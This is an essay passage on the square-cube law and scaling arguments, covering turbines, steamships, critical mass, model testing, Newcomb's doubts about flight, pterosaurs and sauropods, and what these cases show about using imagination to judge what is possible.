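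The enlarged turbine does not collapse, because most of the load on it comes from the wind. If the blade tips move at the same speed as before, the wind's force grows as k squared and its bending effect as k cubed. The structure's resistance to bending also grows as k cubed, so the stress from the wind stays the same. Only the stress from the turbine's own weight grows with k. In the 5-megawatt tower that Sieros and colleagues analysed, weight accounts for about 6% of the stress at the base. In the 20-megawatt copy it accounts for 11%, and the total stress is only about 6% higher. Weight matters more in the blades, because every turn of the rotor bends each blade one way and then the other under its own weight, and over twenty years this can crack it.

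The mass of real blades has grown more slowly than the cube of rotor diameter. The trade magazine PES gives reported exponents of 2.2 to 2.4. At those values a rotor of twice the diameter has blades 4.6 to 5.3 times as heavy, so the blade mass per megawatt rises by 15% to 32% instead of doubling. This is partly because the cube law overestimates the mass of some parts, such as the skin panels, which need to grow only with the blade's surface. The rest came from better design and materials. Manufacturers moved to glass fibre set in epoxy, then to hybrids with stiff, light carbon fibre in the parts that carry the bending. Thicker blade sections also helped.

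An exponent measured this way mixes the effect of size with the effect of time, because most of the small turbines in the data are old and all the large ones are recent. When Sieros and colleagues sorted the blades by technology, mass within each type grew at closer to the cube of size. They also proved, for a simplified tower of one material that keeps its proportions, that holding the stress constant requires mass to grow slightly faster than the cube. The square-cube law still held for each design, but engineers kept mass from growing that fast overall by changing the design.

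Heavier blades per megawatt do not necessarily make electricity more expensive. Sieros and colleagues projected from the trends of the time that larger turbines would not make electricity cheaper. Offshore rotors have since passed 200 metres because, according to Fraunhofer IWES, a German wind-energy institute, larger offshore turbines produce cheaper energy once the costs of installation, infrastructure, transport and maintenance are included. Replacing four small turbines with one large one reduces the number of foundations and repair-ship visits from four to one.

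Some improvements are worth their cost only on a large turbine. A laser instrument that measures approaching gusts, so that the blades can adjust their angle before the gusts arrive, costs about the same on any turbine. Its cost per megawatt therefore falls with the square of the diameter, while the cost of blade material per megawatt rises in proportion to the diameter. If these two costs per megawatt are equal on a small turbine, their sum is lowest on a turbine about 1.26 times as wide.

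### An engine too small to run

Some machines stop working when they shrink. In his 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) imagined a car 4,000 times smaller than usual, about a millimetre across. Its weight would hardly matter, and its parts would be very strong for their loads. It might not need oil, because heat would escape from the bearings before they ran hot. But heat would also escape from the cylinders too fast for the petrol to explode, so Feynman concluded that an internal combustion engine of that size was impossible.

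The burning gas loses heat through the cylinder wall as a small mammal does through its skin. In a cylinder 1/k as wide, each cubic millimetre of gas has k times as much wall around it, and the heat has only 1/k as far to travel. The gas cools about k squared times as fast, which for Feynman's car is 16 million times, but the chemical reaction does not speed up to match. An ordinary petrol flame goes out in a gap narrower than about two millimetres, and the cylinders of this car would be about a fiftieth of a millimetre wide. Model aeroplane engines with cylinders six millimetres wide run on special fuel, so the critical size lies somewhere in between.

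Feynman thought a tiny car could still work with a different source of power, such as an outside supply of electricity or a reaction that releases energy when cold. The electrical parts would need redesigning too. A large magnet contains millions of domains, small regions that each point in their own magnetic direction, whereas a tiny one may have room for only one. He could see no reason why a redesigned motor should not run. (At the other extreme, he counted heat among the drawbacks of a computer as big as the Pentagon.)

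### Coal for the Atlantic

Early steamships had to be a minimum size to make long voyages, because they had to carry all their coal. In *The Steamship Great Western* (1963), the historian Grahame Farr counted at least seventeen Atlantic crossings before 1838 by ships with some kind of steam engine, but those on the northern route had used sails for part of the way. The Savannah, in 1819, ran its engine for 80 hours of a 29-day voyage.

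In January 1836 a group of Bristol businessmen published a plan for a regular steamship line to New York. Their engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, added a short passage explaining that a ship's capacity grows as the cube of its dimensions, while the resistance of the water grows only about as the square. A larger ship therefore needs less power, and less coal, for each ton it can carry.

The coal needed for a voyage depends on the energy the engine must supply, which is the resistance times the distance. For the same speed, distance and engine efficiency, the coal therefore grows as k squared. The hold grows as k cubed, so the share of it that the coal fills falls as 1/k. The table begins with a ship whose coal would fill one and a half times its hold.

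| Length | Size of hold | Coal needed | Share of hold filled by coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| 1.25 | 1.95 | 2.34 | 120% |
| 1.5 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 27 | 13.5 | 50% |

The smallest ship cannot make the crossing. A ship 1.5 times as long can just make it, but only with its whole hold full of coal. A ship twice as long has a quarter of its hold free for cargo. The exponent of 2 is a reasonable approximation at moderate speeds, when much of the resistance is friction between the water and the hull.

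Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on the steam engine, disagreed about the exponent. An article in the *Edinburgh Review* of April 1837, which repeats his argument, says that engine power and coal must grow in the same ratio as the ship's capacity, "or nearly so". Both would then grow as the cube, the coal would always fill the same share of the hold, and a larger ship could go no farther than a small one. The article concludes that a ship of any size could cross without stopping only if it got 50% more from each ton of coal than the best engines of the day did, which is the shortfall in the first row of the table. If Lardner had been right, every row would read 150%.

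Lardner's statements about ocean steamships were less simple than the story later writers often told, in which he proved such ships impossible and was then refuted when they crossed. Farr reports that in a Liverpool lecture in December 1835, Lardner is recorded as calling a direct steam voyage from New York to Liverpool "perfectly chimerical" and comparing it to a voyage to the moon. In Bristol the following August he was more careful. He said he was not against Atlantic steamships but wanted caution, and he calculated at length that a ship could run at most 2,080 miles without more coal, while New York was over 3,000 miles away. Some of his figures, as printed in *The Times*, are inconsistent, since 400 horsepower at 2⅓ tons of coal per horsepower comes to 933 tons, not the 1,348 reported. Brunel was in the audience and pointed out errors, though it is not clear which.

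By 1837 Lardner had softened his position. The *Edinburgh Review* article said that a steamer might sometimes make the whole passage without stopping, but that a regular and profitable nonstop service was doubtful. It recommended starting from the west coast of Ireland to shorten the crossing. At a meeting in Liverpool that September, reporters understood him to say that the voyage was practicable but would not pay. After the Bristol ship began running, Lardner called long ocean voyages "a question not of practicability, but merely of profit" in *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*.

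People were still arguing in 1853 about what Lardner had said. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* denied that he had claimed to prove an Atlantic steam crossing impossible, and said he had doubted only whether the service could succeed commercially without a government subsidy. The *Spectator* answered Lardner's denials by citing the sixth edition of his book on the steam engine, according to which a steamer could travel 2,500 miles without taking on more coal, but not 3,500. The *Spectator* had the stronger case, because although Lardner never showed that steam could not cross the Atlantic, he did publish distance limits that ruled out a direct passage. His doubt about profit was sounder, since the later Atlantic lines relied on government payments for carrying mail.

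Brunel's ship, the Great Western, left Bristol on 8 April 1838 with 600 tons of coal and reached New York on 23 April, having burned about three quarters of it. Four days before it left, a rival company had sent the Sirius from Cork. The Sirius was a steamer chartered from the route between Cork and London, and Farr says it had slightly more than half the Great Western's tonnage. It reached New York about eight hours ahead, according to Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space*, but had almost no coal left. As Brunel's rule predicts, the larger ship had more fuel to spare, even though its route was longer.

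Size explains only part of the margin. Lardner took his figures from government steamers of 350 to 700 tons, and the Great Western measured about 1,340. If the shapes were similar, it was only about 1.24 times as long as the biggest of them, which by Brunel's rule would bring a 150% coal load down to about 121%. In fact the ship burned some 450 tons of coal, little more than half of what its bunkers could hold. Brunel was right about the exponent, but Lardner's estimate of coal use was also far too high to begin with. His ships were old and slow, as Brunel told him, and the Great Western also had sails and a device that preheated the water for its boilers.

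The same ship also faced the scaling problems of beams and machines. A long hull in a rough sea bends like a beam as waves lift its middle or its ends, and the Great Western's 205-foot keel was the longest anyone had laid. Brunel had the hull tied together with 24-foot iron bolts and diagonal braces of iron and wood. When he advised the directors on choosing an engine-maker in 1836, he explained that marine engines of up to about 100 horsepower were enlarged models of ordinary ones. Engines of 160 horsepower or more needed different proportions, because the parts grew while the strength of the metal stayed the same.

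Brunel later applied the argument to a much larger ship, the Great Eastern, which was 692 feet long and could hold enough coal to reach Australia. The hull stuck on its slipway and took three months to launch, and the ship lost money because its owners could not find enough passengers and cargo to fill it. The coal calculation gives a minimum size for a long voyage, but it does not show that a still larger ship will make a profit.

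### Critical mass

In a nuclear chain reaction, the thing that escapes through the surface is neutrons. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three of them. A neutron may split another atom, be lost to an atom that absorbs it without splitting, or fly out through the surface. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on two numbers. Let M be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron would produce in a block so large that none escaped, and let P be the fraction that stay inside a real block. The reaction sustains itself when

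M × P = 1

Uranium atoms split throughout a piece of the metal, but neutrons escape only through its surface, so a larger piece keeps a larger share of its neutrons. In nearly pure uranium-235, each neutron that stays inside produces about 2.3 new ones on average, so the reaction can sustain itself once 43% of the neutrons stay inside. A bare ball reaches this point at about 50 kilograms, or about 17 centimetres across. Surrounding the ball with a material that reflects neutrons lowers the mass needed. Spreading the metal into a thin sheet raises it, which is why plants that handle dissolved uranium keep it in narrow tanks.

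P changes gradually with the size of the ball, but the reaction changes abruptly. If each generation of neutrons is 0.9 times as large as the one before, fewer than one in 30,000 remain after a hundred generations, whereas at 1.1 times there are nearly 14,000 times as many. A small increase in size can therefore turn a piece of warm metal into one that produces energy at a rapidly growing rate until something stops it.

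Size helps only if M is greater than 1. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons without splitting. In a solid lump of it M is below 1, so the lump can't sustain a chain reaction, however large it is. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Chicago got M a few per cent above 1 by placing pieces of natural uranium among blocks of graphite, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Because M was still so close to 1, very few neutrons could be allowed to escape, so the reactor had to be enormous. It contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and was 57 layers high when it first sustained a reaction, on 2 December 1942.

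They already knew roughly how high the pile would need to be from Fermi's measurements on smaller piles, which could not sustain a reaction. He had put a neutron source at the bottom of these piles and measured how quickly the neutron count fell with height. From that he could calculate M, and from M the critical size.

### Learning from small models

Shipbuilders have a similar method, which goes back to William Froude, an engineer who had worked for Brunel. In the 1870s he towed model hulls along a tank in Torquay to predict the resistance of full-sized ships. A ship pushes up waves, and gravity pulls them down again. The pattern of the waves depends on one ratio, now called the Froude number:

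Froude number = v / √(g × L)

Here v is the ship's speed, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The number is dimensionless, so it has the same value in feet or metres. A model and a ship with the same Froude number make the same pattern of waves at different sizes. A 4-metre model of a 100-metre ship is 25 times smaller, so it must go √25, or 5, times slower. To learn about the ship at 10 metres a second, the experimenter tows the model at 2 metres a second. At these matched speeds, wave resistance grows as the cube of the length, so the ship's is 25 cubed, or 15,625, times the model's.

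Friction depends instead on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. To match the ship's Reynolds number in water, the small model would have to go 25 times faster than the ship, at 250 metres a second. No single speed in water matches both the Reynolds number and the Froude number. Matching both would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity, and no practical liquid has a viscosity that low.

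Froude dealt with the two kinds of resistance separately. He towed thin planks, which make hardly any waves, to measure how friction changes with length and speed. Suppose the model's total resistance is 30 newtons, and the plank measurements show that 20 of these are friction. The remaining 10, mostly from waves, become about 156,000 newtons on the ship. At these speeds friction grows by only about half as much, because a longer hull has less friction for its area, so the other 20 become about 153,000. The total is 309,000 newtons. Multiplying all 30 by 15,625 would have given 469,000, about 50% too much.

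Aircraft engineers had more freedom because they could change the air's density. In the 1920s an American government laboratory built a wind tunnel that compressed air to 20 times its normal pressure. A one-twentieth-scale model tested there at the aeroplane's own speed has the same Reynolds number as the full-size aeroplane.

A matched model can still mislead if the tank does not reproduce something that matters on the ship. When a propeller turns fast enough, the pressure behind its blades drops so low that the water boils into bubbles, and the propeller loses thrust. These bubbles do not form around a slow model in an open tank, because the air pressure on the water is not scaled down with the model. In 1894 the engineer Charles Parsons found that his new turbine-driven boat, the Turbinia, could not reach 20 knots. He built a small closed tank in which he could lower the air pressure,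 saw the bubbles, and changed the propellers, after which the boat exceeded 30 knots.

An ordinary model also misrepresents the strength of the full-size structure, as Galileo's friends learned at the Arsenal. Civil engineers correct for this by spinning the model in a centrifuge. The stress from a structure's own weight is proportional to both g and size, so making everything 50 times heavier cancels the effect of making it 50 times smaller. A model earth bank half a metre high, spun at 50 g, has the same internal stresses as a real one 25 metres high, and engineers can watch where it begins to slip.

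## When have scaling arguments ruled out things that exist?

Lardner's limit on steam voyages rested partly on a wrong exponent. The astronomer Simon Newcomb got his exponents right but wrongly concluded that nobody could build a practical flying machine with the materials and engines of 1903. Palaeontologists have used similar arguments to claim that the biggest dinosaurs had to live in water and that the biggest pterosaurs couldn't fly.

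### Newcomb's flying machine

Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), compared two flying machines that are identical except that one is twice the size in every dimension. The larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface, and its engine has between four and eight times the horsepower. He concluded that "the smallest possible flying machine will be the first one to be successful". He expected it to be "the handiwork of a watchmaker", too weak to lift anything heavier than an insect.

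Newcomb added an example in the weekly *Independent* of 22 October 1903, and reprinted most of that article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). In the example, an inventor makes a machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry a button. A copy twice as large can carry two or three buttons, and certainly no more than four. He asked how many such enlargements it would take before the machine could not lift itself, but did not work out the answer.

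His figures imply a size limit. If the original machine carries one button and the doubled machine carries three, the original must weigh a quarter as much as a button, and its wings can lift one and a quarter buttons. Enlarged k times, the machine weighs k³/4 buttons and its wings can lift 5k²/4, so it cannot leave the ground once k reaches 5. A machine two inches wide would therefore be unable to take off if enlarged to ten inches, yet a condor's wings span about ten feet.

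Newcomb left speed out of his calculation when he applied the law of size. An enlarged aeroplane can still hold itself up if it flies faster than the original. Newcomb knew this, because earlier in the same essay he explained that a tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and he reckoned that one ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. Landing troubled him because only speed holds the pilot up, so "once he stops he falls a dead mass".

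The Wright brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the *Independent* article. Their Flyer had 510 square feet of wing, five times as much as Newcomb's plane, so it could stay up at about 45 feet a second and come down gently enough to land on wooden skids.

The Wrights also did not need a new material. In 1901 Newcomb had wished for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or 2.5 kilograms per square metre. The glider that the Wrights flew in 1902 weighed less than 2 kilograms per square metre of wing, and it carried a man. It had two cloth-covered wings, one above the other, joined by wooden struts and diagonal wires. A deep framework of this kind resists bending far better than a flat sheet of the same weight.

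Newcomb knew that a change of design could get around his law. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could combine many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed, and wrote of the law, "I limit it to two machines of different sizes on the same model throughout."

The law had some support in that form. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-driven machine for more than half a mile. Its wings were nearly fourteen feet across, which made it much bigger than the watchmaker's machine Newcomb described. Langley then built a version about three and a half times as wide to carry a man, and it crashed into the Potomac twice, in October and December 1903. He blamed the launching gear, but later engineers have mostly blamed the frame, which was too weak at the larger size.

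Newcomb's conclusion went well beyond his law. He wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying men long distances, and he thought this as certain as any physical fact can be. He allowed that people might fly if someone discovered a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, together with a new kind of force, or found a way to reverse gravity. In the 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought the twentieth century "quite likely" to see natural forces that would carry people between continents. In the book, published after the Wrights had flown, he called this only "not impossible".

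Newcomb was also more hopeful about airships. A craft that floats gains from size, as Brunel's steamships did. He suggested building an airship at least 200 feet wide and four or five times as long. The Hindenburg, which carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 135 feet wide and 804 feet long.

*The Limits of Flight*, published in The Dominion in 1908, reported that Newcomb still did not share the public's belief that flight had made great practical progress. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* pointed out that his machine had required no new force or material.

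### Pterosaurs and the wingbeats of albatrosses

Newcomb believed that flying animals could get no bigger than the condor, which he had heard could barely take off after a large meal. Pterosaurs, flying reptiles that lived alongside the dinosaurs, grew much larger. Sato, Sakamoto and colleagues looked for an upper limit on size by measuring how fast living seabirds flap (*Scaling of Soaring Seabirds and Implications for Flight Abilities of Giant Pterosaurs*, 2009).

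They taped small motion sensors to 26 birds of five species, from streaked shearwaters averaging 0.6 kilograms to wandering albatrosses averaging 9.4. Every bird flapped at two rates, a fast one while taking off and a slower one now and then while cruising. Sato and colleagues took the fast rate as the most that the bird's muscles could manage, and the slow rate as the least that would keep it going when the wind did not help. Both rates fall as birds get heavier. For a bird of mass m in kilograms, the rates in beats per second are

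fastest rate = 6.1 × m^(−0.30)

rate needed = 3.9 × m^(−0.18)

Theory predicts exponents close to these, −1/3 and −1/6. The force from a flapping wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed. Speed is proportional to flapping rate times wing length, so the force grows as the square of the rate times the fourth power of length. Weight grows only as the cube of length, so the rate needed to support it is inversely proportional to the square root of length, or the sixth root of mass. The fastest possible rate falls more steeply, in inverse proportion to length, or the cube root of mass, because a longer and heavier wing is harder to swing. The table applies the measured formulas to five body masses.

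| Body mass | Fastest rate (beats per second) | Rate needed (beats per second) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 kg (streaked shearwater) | 7.11 | 4.28 | 66% |
| 9.4 kg (wandering albatross) | 3.11 | 2.61 | 19% |
| 20 kg | 2.48 | 2.27 | 9% |
| 41 kg | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| 250 kg | 1.16 | 1.44 | 19% too slow |

Sato and colleagues concluded that an animal with albatross-like wings could not have kept flying in winds like today's if it weighed more than 41 kilograms (95% confidence interval 26 to 75), which corresponds to a wingspan of 5.1 metres. They left open the possibility that big pterosaurs had broad wings and soared on rising warm air, as vultures do.

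The fossils far exceed the limit. In *On the Size and Flight Diversity of Giant Pterosaurs*, Witton and Habib (2010) give a wingspan of about 7 metres for the largest *Pteranodon* and 10 to 11 metres for *Quetzalcoatlus northropi*, which they think weighed 200 to 250 kilograms. These are cautious figures. Witton and Habib rejected an earlier estimate of 544 kilograms because it came from a model whose body was nearly three times too long.

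Witton and Habib's main objection was that pterosaurs did not take off like birds, which run or jump into the air on their hind legs. They argue that pterosaurs, which walked on all fours, vaulted into the air off their forelimbs, much as vampire bats do. The muscles that flapped the wings would then also have powered the jump, so an albatross's flapping rate at take-off would be a poor guide to how much weight a pterosaur could lift.

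The bones fit this account. By one calculation, snapping the upper arm bone of a 250-kilogram *Quetzalcoatlus* would take a force of 1.85 times the animal's weight. If a bird of that weight had bones that followed the trend in living birds, 0.82 times its weight would be enough, so its wings would break in flight. The thigh bone, by contrast, was weaker than a bird's. In a smaller species of *Quetzalcoatlus*, at about 22 kilograms, it was less than a third as strong as in a bird of the same weight. A bird enlarged to 250 kilograms probably could not fly, but this doesn't rule out flight in *Quetzalcoatlus*, because its limb bones differed in strength from a bird's.

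Other evidence favours flight. If pterosaurs heavier than 41 kilograms could not fly, it would be strange that the wing bones of the largest ones kept getting sturdier as they grew to six times that weight. *Pteranodon* skeletons lie in rocks that formed hundreds of kilometres from the nearest shore, and the animal shows no sign of having been a habitual swimmer. The claim that a 250-kilogram pterosaur could take off from a standstill is weaker, because it rested on Habib's unpublished calculations. Witton and Habib accept that the largest pterosaurs were too heavy to flap continuously. They think a short burst of flapping could have carried one a kilometre or two, far enough to find rising air.

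The seabird limit was uncertain even for birds. It is more than four times the average weight of the heaviest species in the sample, and the two lines converge so slowly that a small error in slope moves the crossing a long way. If the exponents differed by 0.10 instead of 0.12, and the rates for a 3-kilogram bird stayed the same, the lines would cross at about 70 kilograms. The confidence interval accounts for such errors, but not for the differences between an albatross and a pterosaur.

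In *How did extinct giant birds and pterosaurs fly?* (2022), Goto, Yoda, Sato and colleagues modelled soaring directly. They found that *Argentavis*, an extinct bird of about 70 kilograms, could circle in rising air about as well as a California condor. *Pteranodon* could also soar this way, but *Quetzalcoatlus* soared poorly. It carried so much weight per square metre of wing that it sank at about 2 metres a second and could turn only in wide circles, and rising air near the ground is usually too weak and narrow for that. Goto and colleagues suggest that it lived mostly on the ground and made short flights, like a bustard. Researchers still disagree about whether it could take off. Its bones make mechanical sense only as working wings, so its size most likely made it a poor flier.

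### Dinosaurs in the shallows

For about a century, many palaeontologists thought that sauropods, the long-necked plant-eating dinosaurs, were too heavy to live on land. Matthew (1905) made this case in *The Mounted Skeleton of Brontosaurus*, which described a new exhibit at the American Museum of Natural History. The leg and foot bones did not fit together closely, so thick cartilage must have filled the joints. He argued that on land the animal's full weight would have crushed the cartilage, and the bone ends would have ground against each other until the joint tore apart. In shallow water the body would have been buoyant, and the solid leg bones would have kept the feet on the bottom, like the lead in a diver's shoes.

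Matthew first put the animal's weight at ninety tons or more. In *Dinosaurs* (Matthew, 1915) he reprinted the argument almost word for word but lowered the estimate to 38 tons. He didn't calculate how much load the cartilage could bear in either version. If he had, he would have had to redo the calculation once the load fell by more than half. He relied partly on the authority of Richard Owen and Edward Cope, two great anatomists who had thought sauropods lived in water, against two younger men, Elmer Riggs and John Bell Hatcher, who thought they lived mainly on land.

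Footprints helped show that Riggs and Hatcher were right. A river can carry bones far from where an animal lived, but *Quantitative Interpretation of Tracks for Determination of Body Mass* points out that tracks stay where the animal made them. In the mid-twentieth century, fossil hunters began to find sauropod tracks in sediments that had formed on land. Studies of how the skeletons came to be buried supported the same conclusion.

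Some sauropod trackways show only the front feet, and people took these as the marks of a floating animal pushing itself along. *Digit-only sauropod pes trackways from China* explains most of them as the tracks of walking animals whose hind feet pressed less deeply, or as impressions in a layer below the one the animal stood on. It also describes a Chinese site with only the claw marks of hind feet, which it attributes to animals that walked through soft mud and dug their claws into the firmer sand beneath. Sauropods may have swum at times, but no known trackway is convincing evidence of it.

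Sauropods were also lighter than their size suggests. Sander, Christian and colleagues (2011), in *Biology of the sauropod dinosaurs*, put most species at 15 to 40 tonnes, though published estimates for the largest reach 70 to 90. Air spaces in the neck and backbone lowered their overall density to about 0.8 kilograms per litre, compared with 0.9 to 1 for a crocodile. An animal of that density floats with a fifth of its volume above the surface, so in deep water a sauropod would have floated instead of walking along the bottom as Matthew imagined.

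A sauropod's feet still had to support all that weight. *Softening the steps to gigantism in sauropod dinosaurs* (Jannel, Salisbury and Panagiotopoulou, 2022) used computer models of the hind feet of four sauropods and an earlier relative. With only bones and joint cartilage, the peak stress in every foot was above 500 million pascals, whereas bone breaks at about 150 to 200 million. Adding a soft pad under the heel, like an elephant's, reduced the peak to below 100 million.

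No fossil preserves such a pad, though many sauropod footprints have a rounded heel that a pad would explain. The best reason to believe in it is that when Jannel and colleagues modelled an elephant's foot without its pad, that foot failed too. Someone who had only elephant bones could have used the same calculation to conclude, wrongly, that elephants never walked on land.

### When a scaling argument is sound

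A scaling argument compares a design with a larger or smaller version of itself, so its conclusion holds only if both versions have the same shape, materials and way of working. A difference in the way of working is easier to overlook than the other two. A pterosaur that jumps with its arms works differently from a bird, even if their wings look alike, and an aeroplane works differently from its smaller copy if it flies faster.

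A scaling argument must also be based on the quantity that sets the limit. Newcomb compared weight with wing area when he needed to compare it with lift. In Matthew's case, the strength of a bare joint mattered less than how the living limb spread its load. The theory that oxygen keeps insects small has a similar weakness, because the fine air tubes in their muscles have plenty of room to expand. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that a language model's errors compound as its answers get longer, and his argument also depends on which quantity is used.

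An exponent derived from geometry holds at any size as long as the shape is fixed, but one fitted to measurements is reliable only over the range measured. Seabirds of up to 9.4 kilograms are therefore weak evidence about a 250-kilogram animal. Newcomb had the right exponents but never measured how much margin a flying machine starts with, and his law would hold whether such machines stopped working at the size of a pigeon or an airliner.

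Galileo's conclusion passes these tests if it is about enlarged copies. He fixed the shape and the material, and asked only whether the structure could hold itself up. That depends on the stress in the material, and engineers can measure the stress at which wood or bone breaks. The exponent comes from geometry. A material's strength can change somewhat with size, but this usually lowers the maximum size, because a bigger piece is more likely to contain a serious flaw.

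Sauropods and whales disprove the claim that no animal can be as heavy as Haldane's giant. Even for the giant, the height at which his bones break depends on what he is doing. Haldane's sixty-foot man breaks a thigh bone when he steps onto one leg. Standing still on both feet, he would be using only half the strength of his bones, and he could be nearly 120 feet tall before they broke.

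## What does the law show about imagination as a guide to possibility?

People can picture a sixty-foot man without knowing how strong bone is, because they picture only an outline, and an outline looks the same at every size. A drawing of a giant beside a cottage is also an accurate drawing of an ordinary man beside a doll's house. Nothing in it represents the load on a thigh bone, the pressure of the blood or the heat leaving the skin, so a person can study it at length without testing whether such a body could work.

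People can judge size a little better from moving pictures than from still ones, because they have some feel for how large things move. A brick takes five times as long to fall from a tower 25 times as high, so film-makers who want a model at one twenty-fifth of full size to look real run the camera at five times the normal speed and play the film back at normal speed. Audiences notice if the timing is wrong. People have much less feel for stress, which they cannot see. The science writer K. C. Cole, in Nautilus' *Why You Didn't See It Coming*, is not surprised that people misjudge scaling, since their brains have trouble with big numbers and their senses perceive little outside their own scale.

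### Two senses of "possible"

The sentence "a man sixty feet tall is standing on one leg" contains no contradiction, so the giant is logically possible. Whether he is physically possible also depends on the laws of nature. On Earth, a giant with a man's shape, bones and posture could not stand on one leg. If one person calls giants possible and another calls them impossible, both may be right, because the first may mean logically possible and the second physically impossible.

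Philosophers who write about conceiving usually have in mind a third kind of possibility, called metaphysical possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* describes it as more substantive than logical possibility but not restricted by the laws of nature. Many philosophers hold, for instance, that water could not have been anything but H₂O, although denying this breaks no rule of logic. A world where gravity is weak enough for giants to walk may well be possible in this sense, and the square-cube law gives no reason to doubt it. The law still helps us judge these philosophers' views about imagination, because nearly everyone can imagine a giant and anyone can calculate what would happen to him in our world.

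### Yablo, van Inwagen and Wilkes

Stephen Yablo argued in 1993 that conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that, by his standard, conceiving of something requires imagining a whole world in which it is true, in enough detail to count as a world. Later discoveries can defeat this evidence. Hartl (2016) defends the approach, arguing that conceiving is a reliable guide where nothing defeats it and that its support comes in degrees.

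Yablo wrote about metaphysical possibility, but his account fits the case of the giant well if it is extended to physical possibility. A reader in 1600 who pictured a giant had some slight reason to think that one could stand. Galileo later showed that this reason failed and explained the mistake. The reader could imagine the giant standing only because he did not know how fast the load on a bone grows with body size.

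The account would have been less useful to that reader at the time. He knew of no objection to giants, but he had not looked for one, and nothing in the picture suggested that he should examine the bones. A lack of known objections is evidence that something is possible only after somebody has searched where an objection is likely to be.

In 1998, Peter van Inwagen accepted Yablo's standard but argued that people rarely meet it outside ordinary life. He thought we can know that a table could have stood two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, but not whether there could be a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) recounts his comparison of judging what is possible to judging distances by eye, a skill people can trust for nearby objects but not for very distant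 ones.

Van Inwagen thinks that imagining transparent iron requires imagining the structure of the metal in about as much detail as a physicist needs to explain superconductivity. He describes an easier attempt, in which someone imagines a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize, thanking those who stood by him in his long search for transparent iron, and holding up something that looks like a chunk of glass. This scene leaves open whether the object is transparent iron.

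The picture of the giant fails in the same way. It shows something that looks like a man but doesn't specify what holds him up. But to show that the giant would fall, Haldane needed the ratio of the giant's height to a man's and the load that breaks a thigh bone, which is far less than a physicist's level of detail.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri notice a gap in van Inwagen's argument that explains the difference. He concludes that people cannot know whether something is possible, but he discusses only how they might learn that it is. They might still learn by another route that it is impossible. Showing that one bone would break is enough to rule out a giant, but showing that he could live would require checking his bones, heart, lungs, gut and skin, and whatever else had been overlooked. Van Inwagen's demand for detail is therefore reasonable for claims that a remote thing is possible, but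 too strict for many claims that it is not. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reject his argument for other reasons, including its assumption that possible worlds exist, but they defend a weaker thesis that supports the same caution.

Whether iron is transparent also depends on its thickness. A film of ordinary iron about 15 nanometres thick lets through a little over a third of the green light that enters it, so it is partly see-through. Three inches of iron contain about five million such layers and are therefore opaque. Van Inwagen, however, was asking about iron as it might have been. In *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa*, Tahko quotes him conceding that someone imagining transparent iron could perhaps let physical constants vary, such as Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects.

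If we can imagine different physical laws for the giant, we can also imagine him in a different place under the same laws. On the moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, a step would load his thigh bone to about 17% of its breaking strength instead of 100%. His heart would need a pressure of a little under 60 millimetres of mercury to lift blood to his head, instead of 350. With an air supply and a spacesuit that fit him, he could probably stand. Knowing that a man is sixty feet tall is therefore not enough to judge whether he can stand, because the answer also depends on the gravity where he is.

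Kathleen Wilkes's main complaint against thought experiments in *Real People* (1988), a book about what makes someone the same person over time, was that they leave out this kind of information. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (Muñoz-Corcuera, 2017) sets out her case. She thought an imagined experiment should, like a real one, change one thing and hold the background steady. Philosophers had imagined people who split in two like amoebas, and asked which half would be the original person. Wilkes wanted to know what else was different in a society where that happened, including how a university would cope if its numbers doubled every few days. If the story leaves this out, each reader fills it in differently, and she thought this was why readers reached different answers.

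She put the problem as a dilemma. If the reader sets the story in the world as we know it, the event is biologically impossible. If the reader sets it in a quite different world, nobody knows what to conclude, because that world is "indeterminately different" from ours.

The giant example supports the first half. Two people who disagree about whether he can stand may have imagined him with different bones, or under different gravity, without saying so. The second half holds only when the differences are unspecified. The moon is very different from the earth, but the difference in gravity is known, so the stress in the bone can be calculated. Salviati's machine of perfect, unvarying matter could not exist, yet Sagredo learned something from it, because removing the flaws left weight as the only thing that could make the big machine weaker. Wilkes could have accepted both cases. She allowed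 a scenario to include an impossibility that made no difference to the question, such as a human being travelling at the speed of light in a puzzle about particle physics.

One of Wilkes's own examples leaves part of its background unspecified, because she did not give the size of the object. She argued that people can conceive of an iron bar floating on water although it is logically impossible, because a thing floats only if its specific gravity (its density compared with water's) is below 1, and iron's is over 7. The contradiction depends on a rule of physics as well as on logic, and the rule fails for small objects. Surface tension can hold up a thin rod along both its sides, with a pull of at most about 0.14 newtons per metre of length. An iron rod one millimetre thick weighs about 0.06 newtons per metre, so it can float if it is slightly greasy. A rod ten times as thick sinks, because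 it weighs 6 newtons per metre and the pull is no greater.

### When something real looks impossible

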